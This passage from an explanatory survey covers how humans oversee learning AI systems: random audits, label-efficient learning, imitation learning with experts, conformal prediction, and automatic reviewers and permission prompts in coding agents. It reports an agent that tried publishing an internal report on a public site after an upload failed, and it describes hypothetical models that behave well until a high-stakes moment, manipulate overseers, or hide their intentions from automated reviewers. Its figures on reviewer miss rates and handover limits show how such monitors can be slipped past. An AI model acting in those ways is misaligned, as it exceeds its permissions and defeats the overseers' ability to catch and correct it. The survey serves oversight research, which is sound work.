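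The verdicts must also be independent of the system's predictions. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a forum post on the same method, applies this to an *oracle*, a system that only makes predictions. If investors trust an oracle, its forecast that a company's shares will fall may cause the fall. Developers can remove the reward for such forecasts by scoring the oracle only on random occasions when nobody sees its output. A commenter on the post pointed out that this may fail if several firms hide their oracles' forecasts on different occasions, because each oracle still learns from a market that the others have moved. In ordinary reviews, developers can similarly hide the system's predicted verdict until the reviewer has given their own.

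### What a rare check can include

An overseer who reviews only one decision in 100,000 can spend days on it. Christiano lists some uses for that time in *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*. The overseer can wait to see whether a building stands up before judging its design. They can ask a second AI system to look for bugs in a program, and reward it for finding them. They can ask what action would have been better and compare it with the one taken. They can also have two equally capable systems argue for and against a plan.

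The longer the overseer waits for results before judging a plan, the more likely the highest-scoring plan is to interfere with the judge, for example by replacing the overseer with someone easier to please. Christiano suggests splitting the judgement in two. The overseer first checks, with an AI assistant's help, that the plan won't compromise later evaluation, and can then wait as long as necessary to find out whether it worked.

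He also suggests scoring honest behaviour close to the maximum and detected manipulation very low. Suppose that, on a scale from −1 to 1, successful manipulation scores 1 and detected manipulation scores −1. If honest behaviour scores 0.9, manipulation has a higher expected score only if its chance of success is above 95%. If honest behaviour scores 0, that threshold drops to 50%.

A system that predicts what people would decide after long deliberation can make better decisions than a person who must decide on the spot. Christiano proposes testing this directly. Developers would record the circumstances of some decisions, ask people to consider them at length, and compare their conclusions with the system's predictions and a hurried person's decisions. If the system comes closer to the considered conclusions, there is much less reason to prefer the hurried person. A system that fails this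 test can still make errors that a human would have caught.

### How many reviews are enough

Online-learning theory gives a partial answer. Its standard model starts with $K$ candidate policies, each of which recommends an action in every case. Every action has a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible). The *Hedge* algorithm learns which policies to trust:

1. Give every policy a weight of 1.
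2. For each case, pick a policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and take the action it recommends.
3. Find out the right answer, work out the loss $\ell$ that each policy would have incurred, and multiply its weight by $e^{-\eta \ell}$.

The number $\eta$ sets how much the algorithm reduces a policy's weight for an error. Policies that keep making errors lose almost all their weight, so the algorithm seldom follows them.

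Step 3 needs a label in every round. Helmbold and Panizza proposed a version of the problem, *label-efficient prediction*, in which the learner can see only a few of the right answers. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* gives a simple solution. After each action, the algorithm tosses a coin with probability $\varepsilon$ of heads. If it lands heads, a person supplies the right answer and the algorithm multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta \ell / \varepsilon}$; otherwise the weights stay the same.

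Dividing by $\varepsilon$ makes up for the rounds without a label. If the coin comes up heads 1% of the time, each observed loss counts 100 times, so the estimated loss is correct on average:

$\mathbb{E}\left[\dfrac{Z\ell}{\varepsilon}\right] = \varepsilon \cdot \dfrac{\ell}{\varepsilon} = \ell$.

For $n$ decisions and an average of $m$ labels, the textbook sets $\varepsilon = m/n$ and $\eta = \sqrt{2m \ln K}/n$, and proves that the expected regret against the best single policy is at most

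$n\sqrt{\dfrac{2 \ln K}{m}}$.

*Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2005) proves that the best achievable worst-case regret for this problem is $n\sqrt{\ln K/m}$, up to a constant factor.

With a million decisions, 1,000 candidate policies and 10,000 labels, the average excess loss is $\sqrt{\ln 1{,}000/10{,}000}$, or about 2.6%, ignoring constants. The textbook's constant raises it to 3.7%. If every error has a loss of 1, that means up to 37,000 more errors than the best policy would have made. Labelling all million decisions would reduce the average excess loss by only a factor of ten.

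The average loss per decision doesn't depend on how many decisions the system makes. Ten thousand labels give the same 2.6% for a million decisions or a billion, although the total loss is a thousand times larger for a billion. Learning therefore depends on the number of reviews, and the share of decisions reviewed can keep falling as the system does more work.

The formula also shows the tradeoff in making reviews more thorough. The table assumes 10,000 hours of reviewers' time for the million decisions and, as before, 1,000 policies.

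| Time per review | Reviews | Share of decisions reviewed | Average excess loss, constants aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60,000 | 6% | 1.1% |
| 1 hour | 10,000 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 10 hours | 1,000 | 0.1% | 8.3% |

Quick reviews look best here because the formula counts every verdict as correct. The loss in the table excludes harm that reviewers would miss in ten minutes but find in an hour.

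These are bounds on an expected value, so an unlucky run can be worse. The textbook also proves a bound that holds with whatever probability the user chooses. At 95% probability, it allows an average excess loss of about 25% in the same example. The actual loss is probably much lower, because proofs that cover every possible sequence of cases tend to be loose. If one of the policies never makes an error, learning is much faster, and the average excess loss falls to about 0.2%, again ignoring constants.

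Fewer labels may be enough if the algorithm varies the chance of a review. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) describes a method for yes-or-no predictions that keeps the best possible worst-case guarantee. If one policy is better than the others on average, the method needs roughly $\sqrt{n}$ labels for $n$ decisions, or about 1,000 for a million. But the reviewed cases are no longer a plain random sample, a drawback the method shares with active learning.

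The theory also assumes that a review reveals the right answer, which shows how every candidate policy would have done. If the reviewer only marks the action taken as "bad", we may learn little about the alternatives. In the standard model of that situation, the *multi-armed bandit* problem, the unavoidable loss depends on $K$ instead of the $\ln K$ in the formula above. For 1,000 policies, that suggests around 145 times as many labels. Both models assume a choice among fixed policies, and nobody has proved a comparable guarantee for training a neural network, so these numbers are at best a rough guide to how such a system would learn.

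### What a late correction costs

If people review 1% of decisions, a system that keeps making the same error will have made it 100 times on average by the time anyone sees it. Christiano works through this case in *Handling adversarial errors* (2016). One mistake in the theory means 99 unnoticed bad decisions and one that gets a bad verdict, so a guarantee of at most ten mistakes allows about 1,000 bad decisions. At the 0.001% review rate from his earlier example, there would be about 100,000 bad decisions for each correction.

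The average hides a long tail. At 1%, there is a one-in-20 chance that the system makes nearly 300 bad decisions before the first review. Slow reviews add to the total, because the system carries on while the overseer deliberates. If it makes the error $v$ times a day, and the review and retraining take $d$ days, the expected number of bad decisions is about

$\dfrac{1}{\varepsilon} + vd$.

If a system makes 200 errors a day and a review takes five days, it makes 1,000 errors during the review, on top of the 100 expected before a random check selects one. Doubling the share of decisions reviewed would avoid only 50 of these errors, while finishing the review a day sooner would avoid 200.

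The formula assumes that one bad verdict is enough to correct the system. In the Hedge example with a million decisions, a policy loses only 3.6% of its weight each time a review finds an error. It takes 19 such reviews to halve its weight relative to a policy that got those cases right. At a 1% review rate, the policy makes about 1,900 errors before reviews find 19 of them.

Christiano also gives an example in which random checks almost never reach the source of an error. Someone asks an AI system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, they ask the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and accept the original answer if the three answers are consistent. They then pick one half at random and check its answer the same way. After about 13 steps they reach a single number, and a person checks by hand whether it is prime.

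Suppose the system's only underlying error is that it classifies 1 as prime. Its answer to the original question is then wrong, but all its answers are consistent with each other, so every comparison passes. The random path ends at 1 only once in 8,000 attempts, so the system can give the same wrong answer thousands of times before anyone corrects it. Christiano concludes that people also need a way to direct reviews to the cases most likely to be surprising. Active learning tries to do this, but it relies on the system's uncertainty, and this system assigns no uncertainty to its answer about 1. A sensible plan would probably use some reviews for suspicious cases and keep a random sample to catch errors that nobody suspects.

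### Failing the few cases that matter

A system can have low regret and still fail in every case that matters. Suppose 1,000 of the cleaning robot's million items are signed contracts. A robot that throws away every contract but handles everything else perfectly has an average loss of 0.1%, far below the 2.6% in the example.

Christiano's reply is to compare the learner with simple modifications of itself. Take a policy that copies the robot in every case except one, and keeps any sheet with a signature. The two policies do the same thing with wrappers and phones, so those cases cancel. If $S$ is the set of signed sheets, the robot's regret against the modified policy is

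$\sum_{t \in S} \left[\ell_t(\text{robot}) - \ell_t(\text{keep signed sheets})\right]$.

A robot that throws away every contract has a regret of 1,000 against this policy, and handling wrappers well can't offset it. If the learner's average regret against every simple modification shrinks towards zero, the learner can't keep failing on a recognisable group of cases that makes up a steady share of its work.

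The reply holds only in the long run. For a million decisions and 10,000 labels, the guarantee allows a total regret of about 26,000, which is more than enough to lose all 1,000 contracts. Giving contracts a higher loss than wrappers doesn't help by itself, because the bound scales with the largest possible loss.

Treating the important cases as a separate problem helps much more. If someone reviews all 1,000 contracts, which takes a tenth of the label budget, and a separate copy of Hedge learns from them, the formula gives a regret of about 83. With a 1% sample, which would contain about ten contracts, it gives 830. But someone has to know in advance that signed sheets matter, and the robot has to be able to recognise them.

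### When no single decision matters much

Regret bounds limit the total loss but not when it occurs, so all the errors could come on the worst possible day. Christiano argues that developers should build systems that can tolerate a few errors at the worst moments, because nobody knows how to predict when a learner will fail. He also describes a case he calls outlandish, in which training produces a model that performs well only while its survival depends on doing so, and waits for a high-stakes moment to behave badly. A system that tolerates badly timed errors would be safe against this model too, if training continues and can still correct it.

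Christiano's name for the condition that makes this possible is a *low-stakes setting*, in which no small number of decisions can do serious harm. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that one decision can make to the final outcome if all later decisions are good. Let $k$ be the delay, in decisions, before the system can learn from a case. Over $T$ decisions, the goal is to lose no more than about

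$\rho k \sqrt{T}$

compared with a system that does what people want. If $\rho$ is 1, $k$ is 10 and $T$ is a million, the loss is 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. If $k$ rises to 1,000, the loss is 1 per decision, which is as bad as possible, so the guarantee is empty until the system has made many more decisions.

With random checks, developers don't have to foresee how the world will change. When the robot moves to a new office, it makes errors for a while, people review some of them, and training on their verdicts corrects it. In a low-stakes setting, the errors it makes in the meantime do little harm. This is Christiano's argument for continued training when data drifts, with an explicit limit on how much harm the drift can do.

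Whether a setting is low-stakes depends on how many systems act at once. One agent that formats a file wrongly does little damage before someone notices. If 30,000 agents share the flaw, they can all make the error before the first review is finished. The low-stakes assumption also fails if a system can interfere with the reviews or the training, because later verdicts then can't correct it. Even when the assumption holds, thousands of small changes can lead to a bad outcome although each one looks harmless to the reviewer. More frequent reviews won't help, because the verdicts are wrong.

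Random checks fail most clearly when a single decision does irreparable harm, such as shredding the only copy of a contract, because any review comes too late. Asking before acting can also be more efficient when mistakes do little harm. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), the learner can ask which action is best before it acts, but only in a limited number of rounds. Ignoring constants, the regret bound over a million rounds is 10,000 with either 10,000 questions beforehand or 10,000 labels after the fact. With 100,000 of either, the bound is about 3,200 for labels and 100 for questions. The learner can do better than the best fixed policy in the rounds where it asks first, which offsets some of its errors in other rounds.

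## Deciding during a task when to ask a person

Asking a person before acting can prevent harm that a random check would find too late. But an agent can't ask about every action, so it needs a rule for when to ask.

The basic rule compares the expected harm of going ahead, $pC$, with the cost of a question, $q$. As in the harm-weighted rule for choosing labels, $p$ is the chance of an error and $C$ is the harm it would do. The agent should ask when

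$pC > q$.

Suppose the cleaning robot is about to shred a box of old papers. There is a 2% chance that someone still needs them, and replacing them would take 500 minutes. Asking takes five minutes of someone's time. The expected loss from shredding is 10 minutes, so the robot should ask. But if its software estimates the chance at 0.5%, the expected loss appears to be 2.5 minutes, and the robot shreds the box without asking. Over 1,000 such boxes, people would lose about 10,000 minutes replacing papers, compared with 5,000 minutes answering questions if the robot asked every time.

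The rule is therefore only as good as the system's calibration, which must be better when the stakes are higher. The robot should ask whenever $p$ is above $q/C$, which is 1% in this example. If the possible loss is a million minutes, the cutoff drops to five in a million. To show with 95% confidence that a kind of action goes wrong less often than the cutoff, people would have to check about 600,000 cases and find no errors. For such actions, it is safer to require the system to ask, whatever its estimate of $p$.

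The rule also assumes that the person answers correctly. If people notice only a share $d$ of the errors they are asked about, a question saves $d\,p\,C$ on average. At $d$ = 40%, asking about the box takes five minutes but saves an average of only four.

### Learning from an expert on call

Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before language models could act as agents. In *imitation learning*, a program learns to copy an expert's actions instead of maximising a reward. The simplest version trains on recordings of the expert. But a small mistake may put the learner in a situation the expert never faced, so the recordings don't show how to recover.

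Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show how badly this can go. If the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the expert's situations, its extra cost over $T$ steps can be as high as $T^2\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that is 100, as bad as failing at every step. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects corrections where the learner needs them:

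1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task.
3. The expert gives the right action for every situation the learner reached.
4. The learner retrains on all the data so far and returns to step 2.

With enough rounds, the extra cost falls to roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the learner reaches and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If $u$ is 1, the extra cost in the example is about 1 instead of 100. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

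Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert. A learner trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track. Adding more laps didn't help, because the laps were all so similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds. The game put a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, so every mistake was recoverable.

DAgger needs a lot of human labelling, about 1,000 labels per round and 15,000 over 15 rounds. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that people steer badly when the car doesn't respond to them, which makes their labels worse. Their version, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict when the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set amount. When it predicts this, the expert takes over, and only those situations go into the new training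 data.

In a driving simulator, a learner trained only on recordings drove perfectly with this safeguard, with the expert driving 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly on its own. However, the expert was a program that had exact data on the road and the other cars and could take over instantly. A human driver would need some warning. Zhang and Cho tried predicting the difference one second ahead and saw a similar trend, but one second is very little warning for someone who has been doing something else.

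Disagreement with the expert is also an imperfect measure of danger. As Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, point out, a robot arm can safely take a different path through empty space, while a small difference can ruin its grip on an object. Their algorithm asks for help for either of two reasons. A situation may be *novel*, which the algorithm measures by how much an ensemble of policies disagrees about the action. Or it may be *risky*, with the risk defined as

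$\text{risk}(s,a) = 1 - \hat{Q}(s,a)$,

where $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ estimates the chance of completing the task after action $a$ in state $s$, with later success counting for slightly less.

The user sets a budget for how often the robot asks for help, such as 1% of time steps. The algorithm sets each threshold at a level that 1% of the robot's past situations exceeded. The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the person's own and its estimated risk is below the median, so handovers are fewer but longer.

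The table compares methods on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a ring and threads it over a peg. The handovers and human actions are averages over successful training episodes.

| Method | Handovers per episode | Human actions per episode | Success alone | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings | None | None | 24% | Not tested |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 24% | 85% |
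| LazyDAgger (SafeDAgger with longer handovers) | 1.46 | 13.2 | 48% | 55% |
| HG-DAgger (a person watches throughout and decides when to step in) | 1.49 | 20.3 | 57% | 100% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 73% | 100% |

ThriftyDAgger interrupted people least often but needed the most work from them each time. Whether it saves labour depends on how much time people lose when they switch tasks. If each handover takes as much time as $L$ actions, the person's time per episode, measured in actions, is $0.88L + 43.6$ with ThriftyDAgger and $3.89L + 19.8$ with SafeDAgger. ThriftyDAgger takes less time than SafeDAgger when $L$ exceeds about 8, and less than LazyDAgger when $L$ exceeds about 52. The success rates with help come from only 20 attempts per method.

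Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots while playing a memory card game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the players found 33 pairs of cards. With SafeDAgger, which interrupted the players almost three times as often, the robots completed 3.0 tasks and the players found about 18 pairs.

A budget fixes how often the robot asks for help, regardless of the danger. If 5% of situations are dangerous and the robot asks in only 1% of all situations, it has to handle most of the dangerous ones alone. If none are dangerous, it still asks. The cost rule, by contrast, can produce far more questions than people are available to answer.

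### Paying to see the reward

Sometimes a person can't show the right action but can judge the result. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented at a 2016 workshop, studied an agent that can pay a fixed cost $c$ to see its reward for the current step. Rewards it doesn't see still count. In the simplest case, the agent chooses repeatedly among a few actions, and its expected regret over $n$ rounds is

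$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - R_t + cQ_t)\right]$,

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best action, $R_t$ is the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays to see it and 0 otherwise.

In the worst case, regret grows as $n^{2/3}$ over $n$ rounds, compared with $n^{1/2}$ when the agent can see rewards without a penalty. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000 over a million rounds. The extra regret comes from telling two nearly equal actions apart, because every observation carries the full penalty even though choosing the worse action would lose little reward.

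The best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If asking isn't worthwhile now, it won't be worthwhile in the next round either, because the agent will have learned nothing new and will have fewer rounds left in which to use an answer.

An agent that considers only one observation at a time can stop requesting them much too early. Suppose a robot has 10,000 tasks left and one method that works 45% of the time. A second method failed both times the robot tried it. A standard estimate adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which puts the second method's success rate at 25%. One more success would raise the estimate only to 40%. Since a single observation can't change the robot's choice, it appears to have no value, and the robot never requests one.

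Two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 1/2, and the robot gives this a 10% chance. The second method would then be better by five percentage points, which would add about 500 successes over the remaining tasks, so a 10% chance of this is worth about 50 successes. If seeing a result counts as losing one success, trying for two in a row would lose about 1.5 successes on average, including those lost by using the method that seems worse.

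Krueger and colleagues address this by estimating how many observations it would take to change the agent's choice. The agent requests an observation only if the total cost of that many is below a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing to its current choice. In their tests, this method never quite beat every alternative, but it was more reliable across different observation costs. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) instead treats the decision to request an observation as part of a planning problem, so the agent can search through sequences of future actions and observations.

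Even an agent that plans perfectly may stop observing its reward too early for its overseer's purposes. The proof that it should stop for good assumes that average rewards never change. If users' needs change a month later, the agent won't detect the change because it no longer observes its reward. Christiano's random checks avoid this problem because the chance of review never falls to zero.

The agent also has no reason to ask for information that can't change its actions. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so a chess program gains nothing by learning how good that position is. But if every way of doing a job harms a bystander, the agent has no reason to ask about the harm either, even though its overseer would want to know and might cancel the job.

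In later work, seeing the reward can itself require some effort. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) uses a *monitored Markov decision process*, in which a separate monitor controls what the agent sees. After each step, the monitor produces

$\hat{r}_t \sim M(r_t, s^M_t, a^M_t)$,

where $r_t$ is the true reward, $s^M_t$ is the monitor's state, and $a^M_t$ is an action that affects the monitor. The result is either a number or a symbol meaning "reward not visible".

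In one example, an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but it observes a coin's value only if it presses a button that carries a penalty. A common way to encourage exploration is to make the agent optimistic, so that it gives anything untested the highest possible value, tries it, and lowers the estimate if the result is poor. Here the agent takes the small coin without pressing the button, so it doesn't observe the coin's value and doesn't lower its estimate. Both coins still appear equally valuable and the small one is closer, so the agent keeps taking it and never presses the button.

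A human supervisor can also be the monitor. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers a case where the supervisor leaves and the agent stops seeing rewards, although the task hasn't changed. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls the problem "hopeless" if nobody ever supplies a reward. Better exploration can't bring back an absent supervisor, though it can get an agent to press a button.

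### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

The cost rule fails if the system is overconfident. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that corrects for this by using a set of labelled cases to decide how much confidence is enough. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applies it to robots that use a language model to plan, in a system called KnowNo. The language model lists possible next actions, and the robot acts if only one remains plausible and asks if there are more. A standard way to decide which actions remain works like this:

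1. People collect $N$ typical situations and mark the correct action in each.
2. A program computes $1 - f$ for each situation, where $f$ is the model's confidence in the correct action.
3. It sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position $(N+1)(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up, as the cutoff. Here ε is the error rate that the developer will accept.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action whose score is at or below the cutoff.

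With 99 situations and an error rate of 10%, the cutoff is the 90th score. Suppose that score is 0.8, so the robot keeps every action with a confidence of at least 0.2. Someone tells it to put the cup away, but there are two cups on the desk. If the model gives the blue cup a confidence of 0.55 and the white one 0.4, the robot keeps both options and asks which cup to put away. If the model gives the blue cup 0.9, the robot puts that one away without asking.

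The correct action is guaranteed to remain on the list with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. If the new situation comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th score. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated. A model that often gives the correct action little confidence produces a high cutoff, so more actions remain on the list and the robot asks more often.

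The permitted 10% error rate is an average over all situations, so if contracts are rare, the robot could still get every one wrong. The errors may also be concentrated in the tasks it does without help. If it asks about half its tasks and always gets those right with people's answers, up to 20% of its actions in the other half could be wrong.

Small error rates require many labels. People have to label at least 999 situations for an error rate of 0.1%, and at least 999,999 for one in a million. With fewer labels, the method has to keep every action on the list, so the robot always asks.

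The guarantee also no longer applies if conditions change. If an unfamiliar office makes the model less sure, more actions pass the cutoff and the robot asks more questions, which is annoying but safe. If the model is confidently wrong, as it might be about a white contract after training on blue ones, only the wrong action stays on the list and the robot asks nothing. Labelling situations from the new office and recomputing the cutoff would restore the guarantee, but someone would first have to notice that conditions had changed.

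### Questions and permission prompts

Coding agents pause for human input in two main ways. The agent may ask for clarification when the model judges that it needs more information. The software that runs the agent can also show a *permission prompt* before certain actions, however confident the model is.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stops to ask for clarification with how often users interrupt it. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. This suggests that the model's questions track difficulty, though Anthropic cautions that they may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moments.

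The agent most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It also stopped to gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%) and ask for credentials or access (12%). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. A Claude model produced these categories. The data doesn't show how often the agent should have asked but didn't, which is the error that matters most for safety.

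Permission prompts don't depend on the model's doubts, but users of Claude Code approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time. People may examine a plan more carefully, but a plan may also give them more to disagree with. Asking about plans takes fewer questions, but a plan can't cover what the agent improvises later. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead.

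Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these users had allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. In the cost rule, $q$ should therefore include both the time a question takes and the added risk that a needless question will lead the user to turn off useful ones too.

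Experienced users require approval less often and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is a stretch of work between stops. Anthropic reads this as a sign of active monitoring. But an interruption can come too late to prevent an action that takes effect at once, such as sending an email.

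Among nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a Claude model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. Asking a person to approve only those would mean about one interruption in every 125 actions, but irreversible actions are hard to recognise in advance.

### Automatic reviewers

Developers now use a second model to decide which actions need a person. In *Auto-review*, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the agent works freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer. When it needs to act outside the sandbox, the second model reviews the request and gives a reason if it refuses. OpenAI's documentation says the agent must then find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user.

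*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with figures from use inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way in four cases and asked the user in three. Without the reviewer, all 720 actions would have interrupted someone, so the reviewer cut interruptions by a factor of 240.

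In tests with artificial examples, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions that went dangerously beyond what the user wanted and 99.3% of actions that resulted from certain *prompt injections*, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They warn that the reviewer offers little protection against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do the damage inside the sandbox.

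Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Claude Code's reviewer, *auto mode*, which works in two stages. First, a fast filter checks each risky action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter blocks an action, the model reconsiders it with step-by-step reasoning. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. The table shows what the second stage changed.

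| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by Anthropic staff's agents, wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed (1,000 attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The cost rule can show when the second stage is worth having. Suppose every wrongly blocked action led to a five-minute question. In 10,000 actions, the second stage would avoid 810 questions, or 4,050 minutes, but it would also miss another 10.4% of the dangerous actions. If each miss were as bad as losing 500 minutes, the second stage would save time as long as there were fewer than about 78 dangerous actions in the 10,000. If each were as bad as losing 50,000 minutes, even one dangerous action would outweigh the time saved. In practice, a wrongly blocked action usually wastes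 much less than five minutes because the agent just tries another way, so the filter's caution does less harm than this example suggests.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from about nine misses in 52 cases.

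Anthropic later compared auto mode with people by paying 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replacing one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring, rejected only 13.6%. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, the testers rejected six. Having similarly inattentive people check everything auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

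The software developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But Willison (2026) points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and asks for more independent evidence. He is particularly worried about an agent that follows ordinary-looking instructions to install a software package that steals data. The reviewer would have to recognise that the package was malicious, and the install command might not reveal this.

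Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Making more actions reversible can also reduce the number of questions. The test system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of automatic approval methods, undoes a blocked command and tells the agent why it was blocked. Undoing a command can restore a deleted file, but it can't recall an email or a leaked password.

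Auto mode hands control back to a person after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. This catches an agent that keeps attempting similar actions, but one attempt may succeed before the limit is reached. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the reviewer, at least one of three would get through 43% of the time. The attempts probably aren't independent, since a reviewer that recognises the first is likely to recognise similar ones. The larger weakness is that only blocked actions count towards the handover, so when the reviewer wrongly approves an action, the system doesn't ask anyone about it, even if it is the most harmful action of the session.

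## Guarantees when a mistake cannot be undone

Conformal prediction can hold a robot's error rate to a limit such as 1%. That isn't enough when one error is irreparable, because a robot that handles 10,000 contracts at that rate could still shred 100 of them. Theorists call any irreparable harm a *catastrophe*, whether it is a crashed car, a serious medical error or a lost document. They study what an agent must know, and how often it must ask for help, to have a provably small chance of ever causing one.

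### Why a low average is not enough

A regret bound of √T allows 1,000 errors in a million rounds. If each error has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of making all 1,000 without one is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of the problem. An agent has two actions. The first earns a reward of 1 and changes nothing. The second leads to a *trap*, a state in which the agent earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has to try one of the actions, and either choice leads to the trap in one of the two environments.

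Most theory avoids this problem by assuming that the environment has no traps, or that the agent returns to the start after each episode. Some theorists instead compare the agent only with the best policy from the state it has reached. An agent in the trap performs perfectly by that standard, since every action there earns 0. Kosoy adds that algorithms with such guarantees for fairly general environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

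Trial and error therefore can't solve the problem alone. A person has to supply some knowledge, either before the agent starts work or while it is working.

### Judging imagined disasters

In 2016, alignment researchers proposed a model in which most of that knowledge comes beforehand. An agent works through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of what the agent observed and did. A person can judge whether any transcript, including an invented one, is catastrophic, so training can begin before the agent takes any real action. During a live episode the agent has no time to ask, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as total failure. The two measures of performance are the chance of such a failure and the total reward if there is none.

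The person should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible. If the person judged only outcomes, no agent could be safe in an environment that could produce any outcome. Another assumption is that some policy never makes a catastrophic decision, whatever happens.

With unlimited judgements, a simple procedure works. Before each live episode, the developers run the agent in every possible environment. If they find a catastrophic transcript, they add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and start the search again. A competent learner needs only a limited number of these corrections. The search is the difficult part, because an episode with 100 steps and two possible observations at each step has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of observations. In practice, a second system would have to look for likely failures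 instead of trying every sequence.

Two further results from that period show how much a rough idea of the danger can help. Both study a bandit problem, in which a learner chooses among a few options with unknown rewards and risks. If the developers will tolerate a risk of only τ, they can subtract the risk divided by τ from the reward. If τ is one in a million, the penalty can be as large as a million. A standard algorithm then needs a number of trials proportional to the square of that range, which is 10¹².

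The first result concerns practice trials, where a catastrophe does no harm. The learner draws its cases from a guess about where catastrophes occur, and caps the penalty. If the guess never understates a dangerous case's share of catastrophes by more than a factor of ten, and rewards are at most 1, the squared range falls from 10¹² to a little over 100. The number of trials no longer depends on how rare catastrophes are.

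In the second result, an opponent chooses the cases, and the learner decides in each round whether to check its choice or act on it. A check reveals the reward and the risk but earns no reward. The learner checks more often when it estimates a higher risk, and always checks when the estimate is above a cap. Its regret and number of checks both grow as $T^{5/6}$, however small τ is. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 checks in a million rounds.

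Both results assume that at least one option carries no risk and that somebody has a roughly correct idea of where the danger lies before learning starts. The second assumption is hardest to meet for kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

### A mentor to ask

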